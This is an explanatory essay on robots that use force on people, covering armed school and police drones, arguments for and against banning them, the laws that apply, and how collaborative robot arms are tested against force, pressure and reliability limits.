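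Some American schools are now installing drones to attack gunmen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado plan to use drones from Mithril Defense, a Texas company. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, planned to install 39, according to Blad (2026). The drones stay in boxes until a member of staff presses a panic button or a camera with AI software detects a weapon, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). Facilities Dive reports that company pilots in Texas then fly them. A pilot, not the software, therefore decides whom to attack and how.

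Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones start with a siren and an order to surrender, and use pepper spray if the gunman refuses. They can also ram him at 60 mph (27 m/s). If a drone weighs half a kilogram, it carries 180 J at that speed, about 90 times the energy of the 12 kg robot arm moving at the speed permitted for contact with the chest. A plastic drone may break up and soften the blow, but "nonlethal" is a doubtful description of a machine that could hit someone in the throat or eye with that much energy.

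Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. The security consultant Curtis Lavarello told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might mistake a fleeing pupil or a police officer for the gunman. EFF objects that the published demonstrations use stationary mannequins and that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit people fleeing behind it.

Other robots move on their own but leave the decision to use force to a person. Joh describes AnBot, a Chinese police robot that can patrol independently. It grabs people or uses its electric riot-control device only when a remote operator tells it to.

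### Bans, exceptions and refusals

Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, is mainly concerned about robots that decide for themselves to use violence. The "deadly design problem" is Asaro's name for the question of how to design a robot that might use violent or lethal force, or whether to rule such force out. A robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but other parts of the law on force are harder to put into software. If a man raises one hand and reaches into his jacket with the other, he could be reaching for a gun or his identity card. An officer would consider what the man has just said and why the police are there. Asaro asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force on people, and to consider laws against them.

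Police officers misjudge people too, so a robot that made fewer mistakes might save lives, but nobody has shown that a robot can do this in real confrontations. A software fault could also affect far more people. If a robot's software tended to mistake phones for guns, every robot running it would have the same fault, whereas an officer with that tendency endangers only the people he meets.

Joh expects police to acquire robots that use force, and wants rules in place before they do. She cites body cameras as a warning, because many departments bought them before they had detailed policies for using them. She thinks it makes sense to ban robots from deciding to use force without human input until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She doubts that a ban on all lethal police robots would last in the United States, because police would want them once criminals had armed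 robots. She proposes national rules, with federal funding only for departments that follow them, but this condition would have no effect on a department that pays for its robots some other way.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wants to ban police from using robots to threaten people or to use any force against them, including with less-lethal weapons. It argues that police face too little oversight and have too much protection from lawsuits, and that there is too little research on what armed robots do to people and their rights. A task force could study the question before anyone lifts the ban.

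The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shares many of these fears but would allow exceptions. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, explains its position that killing by remote control may be appropriate in extraordinary situations where deadly force is already justified. He says cases like Dallas are far outnumbered by less serious incidents in which police should not use remote force. He expects overuse to be worse with Tasers and tear gas than with lethal weapons, because police see less at stake. The ACLU opposes armed police drones altogether because they are so mobile and easy to misuse.

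Stanley and the Policing Project disagree mostly about whether police would obey a narrow rule. If police would obey it, a total ban could lead to deaths in another emergency like Dallas. But an exception for such emergencies would expand to cover ordinary police work if police didn't follow its limits.

Welinder is more hopeful. Police may use deadly force when an officer's life is in immediate danger, so sending a robot in place of the officer can remove the justification for shooting, and the suspect then survives to stand trial. She still wants rules that limit how widely police use robots, since too many would dehumanise policing.

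In *No Justice, No Robots*, Williams and Haring argue that roboticists should refuse to work with American police at all. They say collaboration requires trust, and the record of American policing doesn't justify it. Police might misuse the robot. Even if they didn't, the partnership would improve the police's reputation and might deter students whose communities police have mistreated from entering robotics. This argument applies even to a robot that only defuses bombs. Williams and Haring say that police in Bangor, Maine, strapped explosives to a robot in 2018 and bombed the home of a mentally ill man.

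Those who want researchers to refuse to work with police believe that police would struggle to acquire and use robots without roboticists' help. But officers in Dallas turned a robot they already had into a weapon during a standoff, which suggests otherwise. Refusal could slow the development of purpose-built armed robots, but it would also deprive police of better bomb-disposal robots, which keep people out of danger.

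### Whether distance reduces force or increases it

Welinder's case depends on people using less force when they are out of danger. Her opponents fear that police will use force more often if it is easy and safe for them. Both could be right. Suppose officers use force 100 times a year and seriously injure 20 people. If robots halve the risk of serious injury each time but officers use force three times as often, they will seriously injure 30.

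There is good evidence that danger makes officers' decisions worse. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) asked 36 police officers to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects in a video who either had a gun or surrendered. When a device could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers, they shot at surrendering suspects more often. A robot's operator doesn't face that threat, but has to rely on the robot's cameras, while the officers could see the suspects directly. Stanley warns that this poorer view, or a weak signal, could lead to force against the wrong person.

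A robot also separates the operator from the person who gets hurt, which may have the opposite effect. In the psychologist Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, 65 per cent of participants gave what they thought was the strongest electric shock when the victim was in another room. This fell to 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when participants had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Participants were obeying an experimenter, and some may have suspected that the shocks were fake, so the percentages don't transfer to police. But the results support Isaacs and colleagues' concern that an operator may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen. Isaacs and colleagues add that several people may share a remote decision, which could weaken each one's sense of responsibility or let the calmest prevail.

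The closest evidence on overuse comes from Tasers, which also let officers use force at less risk to themselves. Ba and Grogger (2018) studied Chicago, where police began giving Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010. Taser use rose sharply. The number of incidents involving force rose at first, then returned to about its earlier level, because officers used Tasers in place of other kinds of force, though not in place of guns. Fewer officers got hurt, but the number of injured suspects stayed about the same.

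Ariel and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with the City of London police, in which officers carried Tasers on some shifts and not on others. Police used force 48 per cent more often on the Taser shifts but fired the Tasers only twice in a year, so most of the extra force must have been of other kinds, such as handcuffing. Ariel and colleagues suggest that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. If so, a visibly armed robot could make a confrontation worse without firing anything.

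These studies are a poor guide to how often police would use robots. An officer carries a Taser on her belt, while a bomb-disposal robot has to come by van, which discourages casual use. A drone that arrives within 15 seconds removes that obstacle. An officer using a Taser also has to stand within a few metres of the suspect, so she has more reason than a distant operator to avoid the encounter.

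The evidence from police drones is encouraging, but it comes from unarmed drones. Isaacs and colleagues report that drone operators in Chula Vista dealt with nearly a quarter of the calls they attended without sending officers. Many of those calls may have been trivial, but each time a camera was enough to avoid an encounter with officers that could have ended in force.

On balance, there are good reasons to let police officers use robots to look at a dangerous scene from a distance. The case for letting them use weapons through those robots is much weaker, because it depends on robots replacing shootings, and Tasers did not replace shootings in Chicago.

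### Remote control, unarmed holding and autonomous force

People often argue about "killer robots" as though they were all alike. A remote-controlled robot with a weapon, an unarmed robot that blocks or holds someone, and a robot that selects force itself raise different problems:

| Argument | Remote-controlled, armed | Unarmed, blocks or holds | Selects force itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can't judge when violence is justified | Doesn't apply, because a person judges | Applies if the robot decides when to act | Applies fully |
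| A distant operator sees too little and feels too detached | Applies fully | Applies if someone operates it remotely | Applies to the designer, who never sees the person at all |
| Easy force leads to overuse | Applies | Applies, but each use should do less harm | Applies most, because operators' time no longer limits use |
| Removing officers from danger reduces deadly force | Applies | Applies | Applies, if the robot judges well enough |
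| Roboticists shouldn't help American police | Applies to police robots | Applies to police robots | Applies to police robots |

The categories overlap. The care robot that steps between a visitor and an old man is unarmed, but it decides for itself what force to use, so Asaro's doubts about judgement apply to it. Its mistakes do less harm, though, because it can move aside if it blocks a harmless visitor, while a robot that wrongly fires a Taser can't undo the shock or the fall.

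A robot with a human operator isn't always remote-controlled in practice. Suppose software picks a suspect and gives the operator two seconds to approve a shot. If she can't check the software's reasons in that time, she will probably accept its choice, and the robot is then close to choosing to use force on its own. Joh makes a similar point about artificial intelligence whose reasoning its operator can't follow. The operator makes a real decision only if she has enough time and a clear view, and if the robot does nothing when she fails to respond.

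Robot force is easiest to defend when an unarmed robot protects a third person, stays within strict limits on force and time, and lets people leave. The Policing Project would restrict even this for police. Its separate rule on contact would bar a police robot from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except to protect them during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. A robot shielding someone from a beating might qualify only if "hazard" includes an attacker. The rule is sensible for a patrol robot that could otherwise detain people on the street, but it should have a clear exception for stopping an assault.

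The case for banning robots that select and fire a weapon is strong. Such a robot would combine untested judgement with force that nobody can take back, and the Taser studies give little reason to expect fewer shootings in return. The case against armed robots under remote control is less clear. Dallas shows that an emergency can justify using one if deadly force is already lawful, but a general permission for less-lethal weapons would cover far more incidents, and Stanley expects the most abuse there.

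### The rules on armed robots

The ordinary law on force applies whatever the weapon, so, as Stanley explains, an American court generally asks the same constitutional questions about a remote-controlled robot as about a gun or a fist. Few rules are written specifically for robots. A few states restrict armed police drones. Maine forbids police to use them, while North Dakota's 2015 law bans only lethal weapons on them. Guariglia (2026) is therefore too sweeping in writing, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots.

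A 2018 federal law also forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. A dangerous weapon here means one that can readily cause death or serious injury, so pepper spray may not count. The law doesn't apply to robots on the ground, and the FAA doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, where the school drones are meant to work. Bindman cites a figure of about 1,500 American police agencies with drone programmes, so the National Police Association (2026), which supports a bill for a trial of nonlethal police drones, must be wrong that the 2018 law generally bars police from flying drones in federal airspace.

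Cities have mostly relied on policy. San Francisco bans deadly force by robots, but EFF considers the ban too narrow because it doesn't cover weapons such as pepper spray and Tasers. In New York, police policy forbids arming robots, and a council member announced a bill in 2026 to make the ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The bill doesn't cover drones. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) had recommended an earlier New York bill as a model for elsewhere.

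Manufacturers' promises fill some of the gaps. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) notes that Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot several police forces use, has pledged not to weaponise its robots. But a company can change its position. EFF reports that the chief executive of Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, now says companies are misguided to stop the military from arming their products. Axon, which makes Tasers, halted work on a Taser drone in 2022 after members of its ethics board resigned, but Isaacs and colleagues say it hasn't given up the idea.

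In England and Wales, the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits private possession of pepper spray and stun guns without special authority. A care home therefore couldn't lawfully fit them to a robot, whoever was controlling it. The Act doesn't prohibit the robot from holding someone's arm, which would fall under the ordinary rules on reasonable force.

The Massachusetts bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would cover robots holding people as well as robots with weapons. It would make it a crime to own or operate a robot with a weapon, including a weapon that sprays irritants. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public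 Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). On 20 July it still needed the Senate's approval, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

The bill would also make it a crime to knowingly use a robot to physically restrain someone, punishable by up to two and a half years in jail for a first offence. It makes no exception for protecting a third person. A care home that set up its robot to hold an attacker's forearm for a few seconds could therefore be breaking the law, unless a court accepted that it was defending the victim. A robot that stands in the attacker's way but never takes hold of him would be a safer design under such a law.

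## Testing whether a robot keeps to its limits

A care home that wants its robot to hold an attacker's forearm with no more than 100 N needs to have the force measured rather than rely on the number in the software. The established method comes from factories, where a tester makes the robot collide with an instrument that stands in for a worker.

### Measuring a collision

The tester first lists the contacts that could happen. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the usual ones: a worker reaches into the robot's path, leans over to watch, clears a fault or grabs a falling part, or the arm bumps into them. The list also includes foreseeable misuse. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project, gives the example of an operator who suddenly reaches in to straighten a slipped component. It normally leaves out vandalism and a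 worker losing consciousness.

For each contact, the tester chooses the body part at risk and looks up its force and pressure limits. The instrument then has to imitate that body part. It has a plate resting on a spring, with a rubber pad on top. These are some of DGUV's settings, with the rubber's hardness on the Shore A scale, where a car tyre scores about 65:

| Body region | Spring (N/mm) | Pad thickness | Pad hardness |
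|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 150 | 7 mm | 70 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 7 mm | 70 |
| Chest | 25 | 7 mm | 70 |
| Back and shoulders | 35 | 14 mm | 30 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 21 mm | 10 |

A sensor under the spring records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a thin foil on the pad records the pressure. The tester fixes the instrument to a support at least 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring, because a support that flexed would absorb some of the impact and lower the reading.

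The robot warms up for an hour, then runs its final program with the tool and workpiece it will use at work. The tester switches off any force-reducing feature that isn't safety-rated, meaning nobody has shown it to be reliable enough to protect people. COVR recommends three repeats of each test, and the robot fails if any reading exceeds a limit.

A fixed instrument can't recoil as a free hand or chest would. ISO (2023) published an international test method, ISO/PAS 5672, that offers two solutions: let the measuring unit move, or convert the reading from a fixed one. In the model of two masses and a spring, the conversion multiplies the peak force by

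√(m_H / (m_R + m_H))

For the 12 kg arm in the earlier examples, this factor is 0.22 for the hand and 0.88 for the chest. With a spring matched to the body part, a reading of 300 N on a fixed device corresponds to about 65 N on a free hand and 263 N on a free chest. DGUV's *Test apparatus* describes corrections, derived from tests on volunteers, that also account for posture and speed.

Testers sometimes save time by using only the hardest springs. DGUV's 2017 guidance allows a single 75 N/mm spring if the robot can't reach the head or neck, because changing springs had made little difference to the measured force. DGUV later found that companies often used only the two hardest springs and therefore misjudged the hazard, which meant the robot might exceed the permitted load. It also found that springs and rubber imitate some body parts poorly, and has since used pendulum tests on volunteers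 to work out how better instruments should respond. In the meantime, fitting the spring that matches the body part is safer.

### A worked example

Suppose a gripper traps a worker's palm against a fixture. ISO's force limits for the hand are 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. The middle column below shows an invented but plausible result for an arm that stops and locks its brakes. The last column shows the same arm programmed to back away instead.

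| Time after contact | Stops and locks | Stops and backs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 215 N | 215 N |
| 0.1 s | 165 N | 160 N |
| 0.3 s | 154 N | 30 N |
| 0.5 s | 152 N | 0 N |
| 2 s | 152 N | 0 N |

The first version's peak force is 65 N below the limit, but it fails on sustained force because it is still squeezing the hand with 152 N after half a second. A tester who checked only the peak would have approved it. The second version stays within both limits.

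Now that the force is acceptable, the tester measures pressure, following the order COVR suggests. The foil shows 340 N/cm² where the gripper's edge met the palm. The limits there are 520 N/cm² for a brief contact and 260 N/cm² for a sustained one. This kind of foil records only the highest pressure at each point, not when it occurred, so COVR has the tester compare 340 N/cm² with both limits. The reading exceeds the limit for sustained contact, so the robot fails again, even though it released the hand within half a second.

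The robot would probably have passed if the sensor had recorded pressure over time. Rounding off the edge is the better remedy because it also helps if the arm fails to back away. DGUV's usual order is to reduce the force and speed settings first, then change the design if the pressure is still too high.

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program and recommends locking the controller so that only authorised people can alter it. DGUV calls for yearly inspections because worn joints and brakes, crashes and repairs can change the forces the robot exerts.

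### Why an arm can't pass by itself

The pressure failure in this example came from the gripper, which the arm's manufacturer may never have seen. ISO revised its standard with this problem in mind. Zanella and colleagues explain that under ISO 10218-2:2025, only an application, not a robot, can count as collaborative. They warn that people who believe collaborative robots are safe by design may neglect other protection.

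The clearest case is Nelson Shea's example of a weak robot holding a knife. Suppose the arm can push with only 10 N, and the blade touches the skin along a strip 1 cm long and 0.05 mm wide. The pressure is 2,000 N/cm², more than three times ISO's highest limit for brief contact with the hand. Those limits also don't cover blades. She said in Control Design that such an application needs a proper guard.

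European law already divides responsibility in a similar way. According to DGUV's guidance, the arm alone is "partly completed machinery". The company that combines it with a tool and a workplace has to assess the risks, put its own name on the system and declare that the whole machine complies. A factory that later swaps a suction cup for a metal gripper needs new measurements, even if the arm and its program stay the same.

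### How reliable the safety function must be

A robot that passes its test could still injure someone later if the circuit that limits its speed fails. DGUV therefore requires the functions that monitor force, speed and position to meet category 3 and performance level d, both defined in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1.

Category 3 means that no single fault may disable the protection. A designer might measure a joint's speed through two independent channels and let either one stop the arm. If one sensor sticks, the other still works, and the disagreement between them usually reveals the fault. Several undetected faults together can still defeat the system.

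Performance level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, on average. A single robot running continuously would take 114 years to reach a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, runs for two million hours a year, so its owners could expect up to two such failures annually. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can injure someone only if a person is in the way at the time.

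Camera systems that recognise people are far from meeting performance level d. Suppose a system misses a person once in 10,000 encounters, and people approach the robot ten times an hour. It would fail once every 1,000 hours on average, a thousand times as often as that level allows. The robot's force limit therefore can't depend on the camera recognising a person.

### How robots injure workers

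Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that American employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries in 54 of these accidents, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27 injuries in the other 23, mostly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

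That is about ten accidents a year. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) gives 9,034 severe-injury reports from all causes in 2024, from a system that covers about half of American workers. Robot accidents are a small part of the total, but few people work near robots, so this doesn't show that robots are safer than other machines.

Minor injuries look different. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the commonest diagnoses. These were the main causes:

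| What happened | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| An object or machine struck the worker | 28% |
| Overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts | 21% |
| The worker struck an object or machine | 15% |
| Equipment caught or squeezed the worker | 13% |
| Fall, slip or trip | 11% |

Even a perfect force limit would mainly help with the 41 per cent of claims in which something struck or squeezed the worker, and in some of those the object may not have been the robot. Falls accounted for 30 per cent of the total cost.

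Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. New safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest, but they had no reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate injury rates. ISO/TS 15066 appeared in 2016, too late to explain most of a trend that began in 2001. The claims data also omit many injuries, because very large employers often insure themselves and some workers never file a claim.

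Suresh and colleagues classed 76 per cent of the claims as collaborative, meaning that people were working with the robots. They judged this from descriptions of one to three sentences, and counted tasks such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show how many of the robots had force limits.

OSHA adds that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing or adjustment. A collision test of the finished program in normal operation is weak evidence of safety in these situations. The South Korean worker crushed at the vegetable distribution centre was checking a sensor, and a force test on the palletising program might not have revealed the danger he faced.

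### Where the procedure breaks down

The factory test relies on the robot repeating the movement the tester measured. A learned controller may choose a slightly different path every time, so there is no final program to test, and retraining it changes every movement. Any gentleness the controller has learned doesn't count in the test, because the tester has to switch off anything that isn't safety-rated.

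One solution is to ignore the learned controller and test the safety filter beneath it. The tester drives the arm at the highest speed the filter permits, in the postures and with the tools that produce the most force. If the results are acceptable, the learned controller can choose any movement within those bounds, though this approach makes the robot slower. Similarly, COVR requires the tester to run a robot at full speed if it has no function to limit its collision energy.

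Testing robots for use in homes raises further problems. A factory tester can list the places where an arm might trap a hand, but a family moves its chairs and leaves toys on the floor. Toddlers may also hang from the arm, which is normal at their age, but a factory's risk assessment might class it as vandalism if an adult did it. The test springs and limits are based on adults. ISO's test method covers only professional use and excludes consumer and medical robots, though testers may use its measurements elsewhere if they are suitable.

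Legged robots don't fit the method because a fall has no programmed path, and the force depends on where the person is standing. COVR's protocol covers arms without a mobile base. A tester could push a humanoid over onto an instrument, but would need to repeat this for many postures, surfaces and directions. A successful emergency stop might also cause the fall being measured.

### How many trials without harm are enough

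For a robot whose movements vary, testers can count how often it causes harm. Suppose the true probability of harm in each trial is p. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can reject any value of p that high or higher. Solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no harmful events in n trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

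| Claim about the rate of harm | Trials needed with no harm |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

In the 360 handovers that Mulkana and colleagues ran on a real arm, the force never exceeded 10 N. This puts the rate of harder contact below about 1 in 120, with 95 per cent confidence, but can't confirm the rate of 1 in 500 that they found in simulation. The trials also involved only 12 people. If one person in ten tends to grab at the gripper, there is a 28 per cent chance that a group of 12 includes nobody who does.

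By the same calculation, three repeats without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Three repeats are often enough for a programmed arm, because it moves almost identically each time and the tester has chosen the dangerous moment to test. They would be nearly useless for a learned controller that behaves differently on each attempt.

A single harmful event raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the software during testing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars and calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

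### Getting more from each trial, and watching the robot at work

Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on dangerous moments. Suppose someone reaches into a robot's path once in 1,000 cycles, and harm can happen only then. If testers stage 3,000 such reaches with a dummy hand and none causes harm, the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 reaches, or 1 in a million cycles. Ordinary trials would need three million cycles to show the same thing. This method depends on testers knowing how often people reach in and not overlooking other ways people could get hurt.

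Testers can use simulators to run millions of trials cheaply and search for the conditions most likely to cause a failure. But simulated trials without failures show only that harm is rare in the simulator, so testers still need physical trials to check that simulated collisions match real ones.

Runtime monitoring continues the test once the robot is in use. Zanella and colleagues propose that a robot continuously track and adjust the energy it exchanges with its surroundings. This works whatever the controller is designed to do, but the monitor must still be set to the right limit for the person in front of the robot.

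Other monitors look for signs that a learned controller is failing. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared a robot's successive plans, because inconsistent plans often precede failure. They also used a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task was progressing, and the two methods together caught more failures than either alone. However, a robot that misidentifies a person as a box with high confidence may still produce consistent plans, and a vision-language model is too slow to stop a collision already under way.

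According to Koetsier, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit says developers should earn trust by showing how their robots learn from every failure. iMerit has a commercial interest in this, but Cass is right that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare events. Constant learning conflicts with the 3/n rule, however, because each update produces a new controller with no track record. Developers can reduce this problem by leaving the safety filter unchanged while they improve the controller above it, so that the evidence about the filter remains valid.

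### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU will soon require some of this monitoring by law. Its Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the old directive. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives had asked to delay some requirements on control systems and protection against tampering until December 2027.

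The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including foreseeable misuse, and to take account of the stress of working beside one, but it sets no force limits in newtons. A machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Software that performs a safety function must record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. An independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour, though it is less clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before it goes on sale.

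A second law, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force on 27 July 2026 and changed how the machinery regulation deals with AI. EUROGIP explains that it spares machinery makers a separate assessment under the EU's AI Act and moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards developed under the AI Act to show that they comply.

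The machinery rules don't yet have their own harmonised standards for AI, which would give manufacturers an agreed way to prove compliance. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess the risks using current technical standards, and should consider the latest science to avoid liability. A company that relied on ISO's 280 N limit for a blow to the chest might therefore have to explain why it ignored the 110 N figure that Behrens and Pliske published in 2019.
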